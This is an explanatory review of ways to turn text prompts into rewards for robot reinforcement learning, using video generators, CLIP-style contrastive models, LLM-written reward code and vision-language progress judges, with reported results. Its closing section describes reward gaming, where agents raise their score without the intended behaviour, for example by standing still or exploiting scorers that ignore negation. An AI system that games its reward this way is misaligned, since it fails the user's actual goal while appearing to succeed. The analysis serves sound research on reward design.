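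By default, SILVR doesn't use AnimateDiff in Meta-World. The planner there improved with or without it, which Luo and colleagues attribute to the difference between simulated scenes and the real ones on the internet. On a real robot arm, which had to push a cup or open a drawer of a colour missing from its training videos, the planner improved steadily with AnimateDiff but stagnated or got worse without it. Internet knowledge seems to help most when the camera shows the real world. Luo and colleagues have tested the generator as a reward only in simulation, where the images suit it least.

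## Is it better to generate the desired video and reward resemblance to it?

A generator can also produce a video of the desired behaviour, and the agent then earns reward for resembling that video. The generator must produce good videos as well as judge behaviour well, because the agent is also rewarded for copying any mistakes in the video. The adapted generators showed that a model can have one of these abilities without the other.

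A generated video shows the stages of a task in order, which a TADPoLe score doesn't. If an arm has reached the position shown in the third frame, the program can reward it for moving towards the fourth. Generating a video can also take less computation, because its many denoising passes are needed only once per attempt or even once per training run, whereas TADPoLe runs its generator at every step.

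The program also needs a way to measure resemblance. Comparing pixels works badly, since a small shift of the whole picture can change them more than a gripper's movement does. Most methods therefore use an encoder, a network that turns a picture or clip into a vector. They compare the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

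### Eight pictures to match in order

*TeViR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds such a reward for robot arms. At the start of each attempt, a video model receives a picture of the scene and an instruction such as "Close a window." It generates eight images, numbered 0 to 7, the first of which is the real starting scene. It does this for three cameras at once (one to the left, one above and one close to the object), because the arm often hides the object from a single camera. The agent begins with only the start of the sequence unlocked, and the program scores each step.

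1. Compare the agent's current picture with the images unlocked so far, averaging the cosine similarities from the three cameras.
2. Find the best match. Its similarity is the distance reward.
3. Add a progress reward of 0.125 times the number of the matching image.
4. Add 1 if the current picture is similar enough to the last image of the sequence.
5. Add a bonus for unfamiliar pictures, to encourage exploration.
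6. If the current picture is similar enough to the furthest unlocked image, unlock the next one.

Suppose the agent has unlocked every image up to image 4. If its picture matches image 4 with a similarity of 0.9, it earns 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 before any bonus. If it skips ahead to a position like the one in image 6, that image doesn't count yet. The best unlocked match might be image 3 with a similarity of 0.7, which earns only 0.7 + 0.375, or about 1.08. Chen and colleagues enforce this order to stop an agent from pulling at a door before it has grasped the knob. Only the bonus for matching the last image ignores the order.

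The method needs some tuning for each task. The threshold for "similar enough" ranges from 0.7 to 0.9, and the weights of the three cameras also vary. The view from above has the most weight for closing a window, and the close view for opening a drawer.

Chen and colleagues tested the reward on 11 simulated Meta-World tasks and on two tasks with a real robot arm, putting a carrot on a plate and pulling open a sliding compartment. They report that average success rose by 49.1 per cent in simulation and 29.0 per cent on the real arm. With a sparse success signal alone, the real arm succeeded in 65 and 90 per cent of attempts at the two tasks, and adding the video reward raised both to 100. The average therefore rose from 77.5 to 100 per cent, which is 22.5 percentage points, or a relative increase of 29.0 per cent. The 49.1 per cent is probably a relative increase too.

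The paper's summary describes both gains as achieved without rewards from the environment, but the agents on the real arm had a success signal from a trained classifier. People also intervened during training, about as much with the video reward as without it. The comparison is fair, but it can't show that the video reward would have been enough by itself.

The simulated tests are better evidence on that point. Agents trained on eight Meta-World tasks for 2 million steps without a success signal. TeViR did well on all eight, while VIPER and a version of Diffusion Reward without the signal failed on most. TeViR's agents still fell short of 100 per cent success on several tasks, including pressing a button. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the reward, since an agent can come close to the generated images without finishing the task.

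### Where TeViR's videos come from

TeViR's generator learned from videos the researchers recorded themselves, not from the internet. For each of the 11 Meta-World tasks, they recorded 30 expert videos from each camera using the benchmark's scripted controller, which made 990 clips in total. For the real arm, people steered the robot through the tasks. Training the video model on these recordings took about 20 hours on one graphics card. Only the part that reads the instruction came from an existing model. The paper calls the generator "pre-trained" only in the sense that it was trained before the agent.

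TeViR therefore depends on expert videos, as VIPER and Diffusion Reward do. Its results suggest that, given such videos, generating a video of the whole task and rewarding progress through it works better than scoring how probable or predictable the agent's frames are. The results give little evidence about whether a generator trained on internet data could produce a useful target video for a task nobody has recorded.

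A later method from the same group needs far fewer recordings. In *Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) started from Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter generator trained on internet data. They found it already modeled the scene and objects but not how the robot arm moves, so they finetuned it on three to five expert clips.

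Liu and colleagues also let the agent follow the video loosely, because an arm can reach a plate by many routes and the video shows only one. Their coarse reward is the increase in similarity to the next target image, with a loose threshold for moving on to a later one. An arm that stays still gets no coarse reward, because its similarity to the target doesn't change. They add a finer reward for closely matching any image not yet reached, so that the agent still learns to make precise contact with the object. They report that with a success signal, agents learned all 18 simulated and real tasks about as well as with hand-written rewards. On 12 tasks without a signal, the method beat its competitors.

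### GenReward adds a video to the benchmark's reward

GenReward, a method by Wang and colleagues, uses CogVideoX to generate a goal video and computes two scores from it. The first score compares 16 evenly spaced frames from the agent's attempt so far with 16 from the goal video. CogVideoX's video encoder encodes each set of frames, and the score is the cosine similarity between the two encodings.

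The second score concerns a single goal picture. CLIP selects the frame of the goal video that best fits the task description. Two small networks, F and B, then estimate how likely the agent is to reach that picture:

reachability = F(state, action, goal) · B(goal)

They learn this from the agent's own experience during the first 100,000 steps and are then frozen. A similarity score can change only after the picture changes, but this score also depends on the action, so it can favour a promising movement before anything looks different.

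The full reward is

0.01 × video similarity + 0.00001 × reachability + the benchmark's own reward

The last term matters most for interpreting the results because, in the main experiments, it is Meta-World's hand-written reward, which the agents received whether or not they also used GenReward.

| Task | Hand-written reward alone | With GenReward |
|---|---|---|
| Picking an object out of a hole | 193 | 582 |
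| Moving a puck between bins | 398 | 822 |
| Placing an object on a shelf | 154 | 814 |
| Picking up and placing an object | 454 | 796 |

These are large gains, but the figures are returns, not success rates. The reward can reach 10 per step, so a 256-step episode can return at most 2,560, but we can't tell from a return of 822 whether the puck ended up in the right bin. Wang and colleagues also average over ten episodes, which doesn't show how much separately trained agents would differ. TADPoLe did worst in the same tests.

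The size of the gains is hard to explain from the published settings. The program computes the video scores only every 128 steps, or twice per episode. Cosine similarity is at most 1 and has a weight of 0.01, so it can add no more than about 0.02 to an episode's return. That should hardly affect an agent collecting hundreds of points from the benchmark. The paper doesn't give the typical size of the reachability score, which might be large enough to matter. But Wang and colleagues also found that removing the similarity score made the agent worse, which is surprising for such a small bonus. Either the listed settings don't fully describe the experiments, or differences between training runs account for part of the effect.

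The paper's comparison table marks GenReward as needing no demonstrations, but for the main version the researchers finetuned CogVideoX on expert robot videos. The finetuning took seven days on 16 data-centre graphics cards. For the Meta-World results they used Bridge, a collection of recordings of a real robot arm. The recordings show a different robot in other rooms, so they are not in-domain data, but they do show a robot picking things up and putting them down.

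Wang and colleagues did leave the generator unchanged in tests on a version of the Control Suite with distracting backgrounds, including the walking test described earlier. When the task was to make a one-legged figure stand, the return rose from 646 to 821. These agents also received the environment's reward, so none of the GenReward results shows what an agent can learn from a generated video alone.

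### One video from an unmodified generator

The cleanest test of that question comes from Albaba, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NIL*. They used generators exactly as their developers supplied them, with no recordings of robots and no reward from a benchmark. For each robot, they rendered its starting pose, removed the background, and asked a generator such as Kling for a video of that robot walking. A single video then served for the whole of training. The reward has three parts:

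- the distance between the agent's last eight frames and the matching frames of the video, after a network trained to recognise human actions has encoded both
- the overlap between the robot's outline in the two pictures, as a share of the area that either outline covers
- hand-written penalties for strong motor forces, jerky actions, fast joints, sliding feet and a tilting torso

The table compares NIL with AMP, an imitation method that learned from 25 motion-capture demonstrations and also received a reward for walking at 1 metre per second. An expert scores 400.

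| Robot | NIL | AMP |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree H1 (humanoid) | 396.1 | 393.5 |
| Talos (humanoid) | 352.8 | 231.1 |
| Unitree G1 (humanoid) | 356.9 | 393.4 |
| Unitree A1 (four legs) | 360.8 | 286.9 |

One generated video thus did about as well as 25 recordings, or better, on three of the four robots. But the scale makes every method look better than it is. When Albaba and colleagues trained the H1 with only the hand-written penalties, it scored 363.6 even though it couldn't walk straight, so most of the 396.1 points can be earned without any video.

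A second measure, the distance between the robot's movement and motion-capture recordings, separates the rewards better. It was 93.5 with the penalties alone, 56.8 with the video distance alone and 46.4 with all three parts. The H1 evidently learned something about how to walk from the video, and the penalties smoothed out the jittery movement produced by copying the video alone.

The choice of generator also mattered. The H1 scored 396.1 with a video from Kling, 370.8 with one from OpenAI's Sora and 366.5 with one from Stable Video Diffusion. The last score is barely higher than the one it achieved with the penalties alone. A video from an older version of Kling led to a lopsided gait, although the score hardly changed.

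None of these studies compares using a generator to draw a target with using it to judge the agent's frames while keeping the generator, robot and learning algorithm the same, so they don't establish which use is better. NIL shows that a generated video can convey a gait without demonstrations, though it needed more hand-written reward terms than Video-TADPoLe, which doesn't penalize sliding feet or a tilting torso.

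### When the video is wrong

An agent that learns by trial and error can still do well when the video is flawed. Chen and colleagues damaged the generated images and compared TeViR with UniPi, which uses an inverse dynamics model to turn the video directly into actions. The table gives success rates for pressing a handle and closing a window.

| Damage to the video | UniPi: handle, window | TeViR: handle, window |
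|---|---|---|
| Light noise (30 decibels) | 90.0%, 83.3% | 100%, 93.3% |
| More noise (20 decibels) | 0%, 0% | 96.7%, 90.0% |
| Heavy noise (10 decibels) | 0%, 0% | 6.7%, 56.7% |
| One wrong image in eight | 40.0%, 10.0% | 86.7%, 56.7% |
| Two wrong images in eight | 16.7%, 0% | 26.7%, 33.3% |

UniPi infers an action from every image, so a bad image leads to a bad movement. TeViR's agent tries many movements and keeps those that bring it closer to the target, so even a blurred target guides it in roughly the right direction. Images that are wrong or out of order are more harmful than blurred ones, probably because the agent can't move on to the next image until it has matched the current one.

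Wang and colleagues trained an agent on goal videos in which objects jump from one place to another. Its return for picking up and placing an object was 574, compared with 796 with normal videos and 454 with the hand-written reward alone, so the altered videos gave about a third of the gain that normal ones did. They read this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could also mean that some of the benefit has little to do with what the video shows. Training with a video of an unrelated task would have distinguished between the two explanations.

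The goal picture matters. On the walking task, choosing it at random instead of with CLIP reduced the return from 782 to 663, close to the 640 that the agent earned with no video at all. Replacing the network that encodes the picture reduced the return to 448, so rewarding resemblance can be worse than using no video if resemblance is measured poorly. Using a real video instead of a generated one made almost no difference (784).

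Liu and colleagues found the same weakness. Standard pretrained encoders treated a blurred or distorted generated image as different from a real picture of the same situation, and they were barely sensitive to the small movements that decide whether a task succeeds. So Liu and colleagues trained their own encoder on the expert clips they already had.

A simulated robot can't copy an impossible movement, which gives some protection against faulty videos, so Albaba and colleagues suspect that a reference video needs to look right more than it needs to obey physical laws. But this protection doesn't help when the video shows the wrong event in a physically possible way. In *Dream2Flow*, Dharmarajan, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a robot follow generated videos directly. One video contained a second green bowl that didn't exist, and the robot dropped a piece of bread on the bare table where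 the video had shown that bowl. In another, the bread turned into a stack of crackers. Faulty videos caused 12 of the 20 failures in their 60 real-world trials.

### When the video shows another body

Internet videos show far more people than robots, so generators are best at drawing human hands. Rewarding resemblance to the whole picture would then reward a metal gripper for looking like a hand. NIL avoids this by giving the generator a picture of the robot, but Dharmarajan and colleagues found that generators without robot training often drew implausible contact between robots and objects.

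Their solution is to ignore the body and copy only what happens to the object. For a simulated door, they asked for a video in which "the door opens all the way by itself to the right". Their program tracks points on the door through the video and reconstructs their paths in three dimensions. The reward at each step is

0.75 × (t / T) + 0.25 × closeness

t is the moment in the video when the door's points best match their current positions, and T is the moment when the door stops moving. Closeness rises towards 1 as the robot's hand approaches the middle of the tracked points. A door that is halfway through the motion shown in the video therefore earns 0.375, whatever the robot looks like.

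With this reward, a fixed arm and a four-legged robot with an arm each opened the door in all 100 trials, and a humanoid opened it in 94 of 100. With a hand-written reward, the same robots succeeded in 99, 99 and 96 trials, respectively. Each robot found its own technique. The four-legged one moved its base to reach better, and the humanoid pulled the door with the space between its fingers and palm.

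This is the best evidence so far that a generated video can replace a hand-written reward for handling an object, since the agents had no demonstrations and no success signal. But it covers only one task, and the reward used the simulator's door angle as well as images. To save computation, the program calculated the current positions of the door's points from that angle instead of tracking them through a camera.

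When the task is a body movement, the method has to account for the body. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) reconstructs a generated person's movement in three dimensions, fits it to a humanoid robot's proportions, and uses a policy to track the result. The policy learned from AMASS, a large motion-capture collection, so the method doesn't need a demonstration of the particular movement but still depends on recorded motion. *Grounding Generated Video Plans in Simulation Towards Versatile Dexterous Controllers* (2026) does something similar for robot hands, reconstructing both the generated hand and the object before training a policy to follow them.

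### Following the video without a reward

Several methods from 2026 skip the reward and search directly for a movement that fits the video. *CASTER* (Dai, Bharadhwaj and Losey, 2026) generates 20 videos of a person doing a task, and a vision-language model discards those that fail to show it. A language model then names the important relations between objects, such as the position of a kettle relative to a cup. *CASTER* gives more weight to moments when the videos agree, and searches a simulated copy of the scene for a collision-free robot path that reproduces those relations.

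On 12 real tasks, the robot succeeded in 76.6 per cent of trials. It succeeded in 42.5 per cent when it had to copy the object's path from a single video exactly, using the same kind of simulation, and in 32.1 per cent when it replayed that path without simulation. Copying only what the task requires therefore worked much better than copying everything in a video, which is consistent with the looser matching that Liu and colleagues adopted for their reward.

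Dai and colleagues also derive a condition for when a flawed video is still good enough. Let σ be the typical (root mean square) error in the relations taken from the video, and ρ the largest error that the search can repair without changing the task. Then

probability of a usable video ≥ 1 − σ²/ρ²

If the typical error is half the largest error the search can repair, at least 75 per cent of videos are usable. The tolerance ρ is large for moving a banana to a pan, because almost any route works, and small for pushing an object into a crowded box.

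Generators differed widely on this test. On four of the tasks, Wan 2.2 showed the task correctly in 71 of 80 videos, and the robot succeeded in 76.2 per cent of trials with it. HunyuanVideo-1.5 was correct in 55 of 80, and the robot succeeded in 79.8 per cent of trials. CogVideoX1.5, a later version of GenReward's generator, produced one acceptable video out of 80, and the robot never succeeded. This helps explain why Wang and colleagues finetuned their generator for robot-arm tasks.

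*EmboAlign* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) filters videos more strictly. A vision-language model writes the task's requirements as short programs, which reject a video if, for example, a block changes shape, vanishes or lands in the wrong place. The same programs then correct the robot's path. On six real tasks, the success rate rose from 23.3 per cent with unfiltered videos to 48.3 per cent with filtering, and to 68.3 per cent when the path was also corrected. Faulty videos that passed the filter caused nearly a third of the remaining failures.

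These methods plan a path for one scene, and CASTER's robot then follows it without checking the result along the way. When the robot squeezed the handle of a kettle, the kettle turned in its grip, which the simulation had not predicted, and the pour often failed. A policy trained with a resemblance reward takes far longer to produce, but it chooses each action based on the current situation and can learn to recover from a slip.

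## Do generators give better rewards than other ways of turning words into reward?

Other pretrained models besides diffusion models can also turn a prompt into a reward. A contrastive model can measure how similar a frame and a prompt are, a language model can write the reward as code, and a vision-language model can judge whether a video shows the finished task. Like TADPoLe, these methods can reward a behaviour that nobody has demonstrated.

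### Measuring similarity with CLIP

VLM-RM, the baseline in TADPoLe's pose experiments, comes from Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*. CLIP has one encoder for pictures and one for text. Let s be the vector for the rendered frame and g the vector for the prompt, both scaled to length 1. The reward is their cosine similarity:

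reward = s · g

The program encodes the prompt once and each frame once.

This similarity also depends on things the agent can't change, such as how much the simulated figure looks like a robot. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore offer an optional correction that uses a second text, the baseline, which describes the scene without the behaviour. For "a humanoid robot kneeling", the baseline is "a humanoid robot". With b as its vector, the program draws a line through b and g and moves s towards the nearest point on that line, proj(s):

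reward = 1 − ½ |α · proj(s) + (1 − α) · s − g|²

With α = 0, this is the plain cosine similarity. With α = 1, only the position along the line counts, which depends on the frame only through s · g − s · b, the similarity to the goal minus the similarity to the baseline. Suppose a standing frame scores 0.30 for the goal and 0.31 for the baseline, while a kneeling frame scores 0.27 and 0.25. The standing frame has the higher plain similarity, but the kneeling frame has the higher difference (0.02 against −0.01).

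Because the baseline already mentions the robot, the comparison isolates the word "kneeling". TADPoLe's comparison with an empty prompt doesn't do this.

Rocamonde and colleagues got their main humanoid results without the correction. They trained agents on eight poses, with four seeds each, and kept the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward. One author then watched 100 attempts per pose and counted an attempt as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the time. The humanoid succeeded in every attempt at kneeling, the lotus position, the splits, standing up and raising its arms. It succeeded in 64 per cent of attempts at putting its hands on its hips, but never managed to cross its arms or stand on one leg. The researchers suspect that its round feet may make standing on one leg impossible.

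Luo and colleagues used VLM-RM to train a humanoid to kneel, and under half of their participants accepted the result. Their study and Rocamonde and colleagues' study used different learning algorithms and prompts, and Luo and colleagues showed the last checkpoint instead of the best one. The simulator's colours and camera position also matter. In Rocamonde and colleagues' tests, kneeling succeeded in 36 per cent of attempts with the original colours and camera, 91 per cent with more realistic colours, and 100 per cent with both more realistic colours and a better camera position.

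They also trained agents to kneel using rewards from four sizes of CLIP. The agents' success rate was 0 per cent with the three smaller models and 100 per cent with the largest, ViT-bigG-14. Yet the agreement between the models' scores and human labels of kneeling and non-kneeling frames rose steadily with model size. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore raise the success rate from 0 to 100 per cent, so a comparison between two kinds of reward model may depend heavily on which sizes the researchers pick.

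LIV and ViCLIP, the other contrastive models that Luo and colleagues tested, turn similarity into reward in the same way. LIV encodes single frames, while ViCLIP encodes eight frames into one vector.

Researchers still use CLIP rewards, mainly because they are fast. Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, subtract the similarity to the agent's first frame instead of the similarity to a baseline text:

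score = 0.7 × similarity to the goal text − 0.3 × similarity to the first frame

Scoring a frame with a small CLIP model takes about 5 milliseconds. On 18 pairs of frames from successful simulated attempts, the later frame got the higher score in 13. Captioning each frame with a small vision-language model got 12 right and took about 2 seconds per frame. CLIP had trouble with small objects, such as a peg that had to go into a hole and was only about 7 pixels long in the image CLIP received. Zhang and colleagues then added the score to hand-written rewards, so their agents' performance doesn't show what an agent could learn from the score alone.

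### Having a language model write the reward

In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a language model turns words into reward without pictures, by writing the kind of reward code that a programmer would otherwise write by hand.

1. An expert describes the environment as a set of Python classes, which list quantities such as the position of the gripper or the speed of a joint.
2. The user adds an instruction, such as "push the chair to the marked position".
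3. The program can also add a working reward for the most similar known task as an example.
4. GPT-4 writes a reward function.
5. The program runs the code and returns any error messages to GPT-4 for correction. This reduced the share of faulty code from 10 per cent to almost none.
6. After training, the user watches the agent and can describe what went wrong, and GPT-4 revises the reward.

On 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks, the generated rewards worked about as well as the benchmarks' own rewards or better. The method also taught simple simulated bodies six new movements. The researchers watched 100 attempts at each and judged 94 to 100 per cent of them successful. One movement was a backflip by a one-legged figure, for which the code had no example to copy.

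A reward written as code can use anything the simulator measures. One line of code can set a target speed, which a video model can't specify. If the simulator reports contact forces, the code can check whether a gripper is really holding an object or just touching it. Such a reward takes almost no compute, and a person can read it and correct it. When the instruction to make a four-legged robot lie down didn't specify which way up, a user clarified it with one sentence of feedback.

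But the method needs access to the simulator's internal state. *DrS* (2024), which presents a competing way to learn rewards, points out that Text2Reward assumes access to the task's source code and to a collection of instructions paired with reward code. Text2Reward learned its six movements without any such examples, but it still needs the description of the environment. On a real robot, the state has to be estimated from sensors. To run two of their policies on a real arm, Xie and colleagues first had to estimate each object's position with a depth camera and a separate model that outlines objects in pictures.

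Reward code from this method did badly with the humanoid in Luo and colleagues' experiments, but they generated the code with GPT-3.5 through ChatGPT, while Xie and colleagues used GPT-4. Language models have also become much better at programming since then, so the result is weak evidence against using them to write reward code in general.

### Asking which picture is closer to the goal

CLIP outputs only vectors, but a vision-language model such as Gemini or Qwen takes pictures or video together with a question and answers in text. One way to get a reward from such a model is to show it two frames and ask which is closer to the goal. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the reliability of these answers on ten simulated tasks, with 100 questions per task. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose correctly 82 per cent of the time on average. CLIP ViT-L-14 averaged 51 per cent, about the same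 as guessing, and was right only 7 per cent of the time on opening a drawer.

A model that can answer in text can still be a poor judge. Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, also averaged 51 per cent, and Qwen2.5-VL, with 7 billion, averaged 63.

VLM-AR3L uses the answers to train two small networks, which then supply the reward, so the large model doesn't have to evaluate every step. One network scores each frame. The other compares the current frame with an earlier one and gives 1 if it is confident of progress, −1 if it is confident of the opposite, and 0 otherwise. The comparison helps when a task returns to the same states. In a simple test, an agent had to move clockwise around a ring. It succeeded with comparisons but failed with single-frame scores, because each position recurs on every lap. Walking has a similar problem, since each stride repeats the same poses.

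On six robot and control tasks, agents trained this way always succeeded, while agents trained with CLIP's score succeeded 67 per cent of the time on average. On four tasks from the video game Minecraft, they averaged 76 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for CLIP and 66 per cent for a detailed hand-written reward. These figures come from the best checkpoint in each of three training runs, which inflates every method's results.

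### Reading the probability that the task is complete

The main approach of 2026 is to have a vision-language model judge how far a task has progressed. The obvious way is to ask for a percentage. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that openly available models understand the videos well enough but are bad at expressing progress as a number. TOPReward therefore never has the model write an answer. It gives the model the video so far, followed by a statement that the video shows a robot completing the task, and asks whether this is true. It then reads the probability that the model assigns to "True" as the next word:

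reward = log p("True" | video so far, instruction)

This probability tends to rise as a successful attempt goes on. The model stays frozen, and nobody has to collect progress labels or train a reward model.

Chen, Harrison and colleagues tested TOPReward on 497 recordings of real robots successfully performing 113 tasks. They measured the rank correlation between the score and time, which is 1 if the score rises at every step. With Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, TOPReward reached 0.94. Asking the same model for percentages instead gave 0.32. Robometer, a model trained to estimate robot progress, reached 0.86.

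However, a score that simply rose steadily with time would also reach a correlation of 1 on every successful recording, even if it ignored the robot. The researchers therefore paired 150 successful videos with the wrong instructions. The average log-probability of "True" fell from −1.68 to −5.04, which corresponds to a drop in probability from about 19 per cent to 0.6 per cent, so the words clearly affect the score. TOPReward could also distinguish success from failure. With a larger Qwen model and an extended version of the score that combines several prompts, it scored a successful attempt above a failed one 96.5 per cent of the time.

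The researchers also tried scoring a video by the probability the model assigned to the words of the instruction. This is close to what TADPoLe's naturalness term estimates, since both measure how well the picture predicts the prompt. It worked less well. They suspect the model assigns a high probability to a word whenever the object it names is visible. If the task is to peel an apple, the word "apple" becomes probable as soon as an apple is on the table. Luo and colleagues have a similar worry about TADPoLe. Asking the model whether the task is complete avoids the problem by making the action part of the question.

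The TOPReward paper uses its reward to give more weight to the useful parts of demonstrations, but never to train an agent by trial and error. For each of six real tasks, the researchers collected 50 demonstrations and trained a robot policy to imitate them. Over 60 trials, the policy completed the equivalent of about 29 tasks with ordinary imitation and 41 with the weights.

### Training a model to estimate progress

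Other groups train a vision-language model specifically to give rewards. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B on videos from 24 sources. Twenty are collections of real robot recordings, two show people handling objects, and two come from simulators. They took 11 evenly spaced frames from each video and labelled their progress 0.0, 0.1 and so on up to 1.0. Nobody had to judge the frames, but the labels assume that progress is proportional to time. If a robot spends the first half of a video lining up a peg, the model learns to score the task as half finished before the peg has entered the hole.

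They trained separate models to estimate progress, to decide whether a task is complete, and to pick which of two frames is further along. On held-out frames, the progress model's estimates were off by 0.30 on average, compared with 0.38 for the original Qwen model. If the test frames were spread evenly from 0 to 1, as the training frames were, always guessing 0.5 would give an average error of only 0.27. The model did better at recognising success. On attempts by a simulated robot, its scores separated good states from bad ones about as well as TOPReward had separated successful from failed recordings.

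Wu and colleagues then used their models as rewards during trial-and-error learning, on tasks from the ManiSkill3 simulator that were not in the training data. Before this stage, the policy had learned from demonstrations and succeeded in 55.6 per cent of attempts. The table shows its success rate after further training with each reward.

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 55.6% |
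| TOPReward | 51.1% |
| RoboReward, a trained progress model | 53.4% |
| Original Qwen3-VL, asked for progress | 54.4% |
| Robometer, a trained progress model | 57.4% |
| Large Reward Models, progress | 58.9% |
| The simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

TOPReward tracked progress in recordings better than Robometer did, but it made the policy worse. Similarly, among the generators that Luo and colleagues adapted, the one that restored frames most accurately gave the worst reward. A score that rises reliably in successful recordings may still be misleading for the unsuccessful attempts that an agent mostly produces.

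The ranking is uncertain, however, because Wu and colleagues trained one policy per reward, and the best model's gain of 3.3 points is no bigger than the spread between repeated evaluations of the starting policy. Even the simulator's own reward added only 5 points, which left little room for differences between the rewards to show.

Their results on real robots are more convincing. They recorded 60 attempts at each of four tasks, used the progress model to pick the good ones, and trained the policy on those. Successes rose from 82 to 157 out of 240 trials. When they used the original Qwen model to pick the attempts, the total was 114, and the robot got worse at two of the tasks.

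### The approaches compared

| Approach | Data from the target environment | Access to state | Cost of one score | Sense of time | Sense of naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen generator (TADPoLe) | none | none | one encoder pass, two noise predictions | none, or a few frames with a video model | only through the prompt |
| Contrastive model (VLM-RM) | none | none | one encoder pass | none, or eight frames with ViCLIP | only through the prompt |
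| Generated code (Text2Reward) | a description of its variables | required | a little arithmetic | exact speeds | only what the code mentions |
| Frozen vision-language model (TOPReward) | none | none | one pass over the video so far | the whole attempt so far | not part of the question |
| Trained progress model (Large Reward Models) | none, but many robot videos from elsewhere | none | about 0.36 seconds | one frame, sometimes with the first frame | not part of the training |

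Differences in scoring time add up over a training run. At 5 milliseconds per frame, a small CLIP model could score the 2 million steps of a humanoid experiment in under three hours. At 0.36 seconds, a progress model would need more than eight days if it scored the steps one at a time. Wu and colleagues scored only every tenth step and reused that score in between, which would cut the total to 20 hours. Scoring twice as often didn't help their agents. Luo and colleagues don't report how long a TADPoLe score takes, so how its speed compares is unclear.

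None of these methods measures naturalness directly. A contrastive model, like a generator, may still give a higher reward to an ordinary stride because of the pictures it was trained on. A progress model has no similar basis for rewarding style, since a robot that finishes the task clumsily has still finished it. With generated code, a user who dislikes a movement can ask for a new reward term, but has to describe the problem in words.

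### Are generators better judges than contrastive models?

Luo and colleagues found that their generators beat contrastive models at poses, walking and robot-arm tasks. The evidence differs in quality between the three.

For poses, Luo and colleagues compared TADPoLe with the largest CLIP model, the only size that had taught a humanoid to kneel, so the comparison was fair in one important respect. But TADPoLe's lead was small except on the standing dog. Rocamonde and colleagues' humanoid, trained with CLIP, reliably raised its arms and often put its hands on its hips. Luo and colleagues present similar poses as evidence of TADPoLe's sensitivity to detail, but these results show that CLIP, a contrastive model, has some of that sensitivity too. A large CLIP model also did better than Stable Diffusion in Krojer and colleagues' tests on photographs.

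The generator's lead was much larger for walking, but there AnimateDiff was compared with ViCLIP, a contrastive video model smaller than the CLIP model used for poses. ViCLIP is built on ViT-L-14, one of the model sizes with which Rocamonde and colleagues' humanoid never learned to kneel. ViCLIP may have done worse than AnimateDiff because of its size, not because it is contrastive. Testing this would take a contrastive video model as large as the CLIP model used for poses, and nobody seems to have tried one with these humanoids.

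The robot-arm results conflict. TADPoLe beat VLM-RM in the original experiments, although both did worse than the success signal alone. In later tests by Wang and colleagues, TADPoLe came last. One of the methods that beat it was RoboCLIP, which rewards an agent based on how similar its recent frames are to either a description or a demonstration video. The comparison table by Wang and colleagues lists RoboCLIP as needing demonstrations, so it may have had demonstrations that TADPoLe lacked.

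For tasks with a visible end state, newer vision-language models now look like a stronger choice than generators. Gemini's lead over CLIP at comparing frames was far larger than any lead Stable Diffusion had over CLIP at poses. VLM-AR3L's agents opened a Meta-World drawer every time, while agents trained with TADPoLe and a success signal did so in fewer than half of their attempts. The two drawer experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, and none of the experiments in *VLM-AR3L*, *TOPReward* or *Large Reward Models* includes TADPoLe or any other reward from an unmodified image generator.

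A July 2026 survey shows that attention has moved away from generators. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the field into four groups: frozen models used as scorers, rewards learned from the order or ranking of frames, models finetuned to estimate progress, and rewards written as code. Its examples of frozen scorers are CLIP rewards, TOPReward and methods that ask a model for percentages. It cites VIPER, but not TADPoLe or Diffusion Reward.

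This is partly because the survey covers progress through a task. Walking has no beginning or end in the way that opening a drawer does, and a humanoid holding the splits for 300 steps makes no further progress after the first few. The survey's benchmarks test whether a score tracks progress, still works in new settings and helps a robot learn, but not whether a movement looks natural. Generators therefore face less competition on poses and gaits, but only because the newer judges haven't been tried on them. It would be useful to give TOPReward the prompt "a person walking", train the same humanoid using TD-MPC with its scores as the reward, and have people compare the result with Video-TADPoLe's.

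## When does a high score not mean the intended behaviour?

An agent learns to raise its score, whether or not that means doing what the user intended. Unintended behaviour can score highly when the scorer ignores part of the prompt, the picture lacks the relevant information, or the prompt omits something the user cares about. The scorer may also make mistakes that an agent can learn to trigger repeatedly. Most studies of these problems used contrastive or vision-language models as scorers, so their results apply to generators only where the cause is the same.

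### When standing still pays

Luo and colleagues warn that TADPoLe could leave an agent stationary on some prompts, because the reward may depend more on the noun than on the rest of the phrase. To use invented numbers, suppose that with the prompt "a dog walking", an upright dog earns 0.5 per step for looking like a dog, plus 0.1 if it is walking, while a fallen dog earns 0.2. Over 300 steps, a dog that stands still earns 150 and one that walks throughout earns 180. But a dog that walks for 100 steps and then falls earns only 60 + 40 = 100, so an agent that can't yet walk reliably may earn more by standing still.

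Luo and colleagues describe this as a possibility. In the clearest observed case, a dog trained with the score from ViCLIP, a contrastive model, struck one pose and held it. Even there the noun may not be the cause, because a model that is barely sensitive to the order of frames would have the same effect.

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested more directly how much contrastive models respond to the rest of an instruction. They fine-tuned scorers based on CLIP and X-CLIP, a video version of CLIP, using expert recordings from three games. They then altered matching pairs of recordings and instructions, for example by reversing the recording or putting "do not" before the instruction. The scores stayed high even though the recordings no longer matched the instructions.

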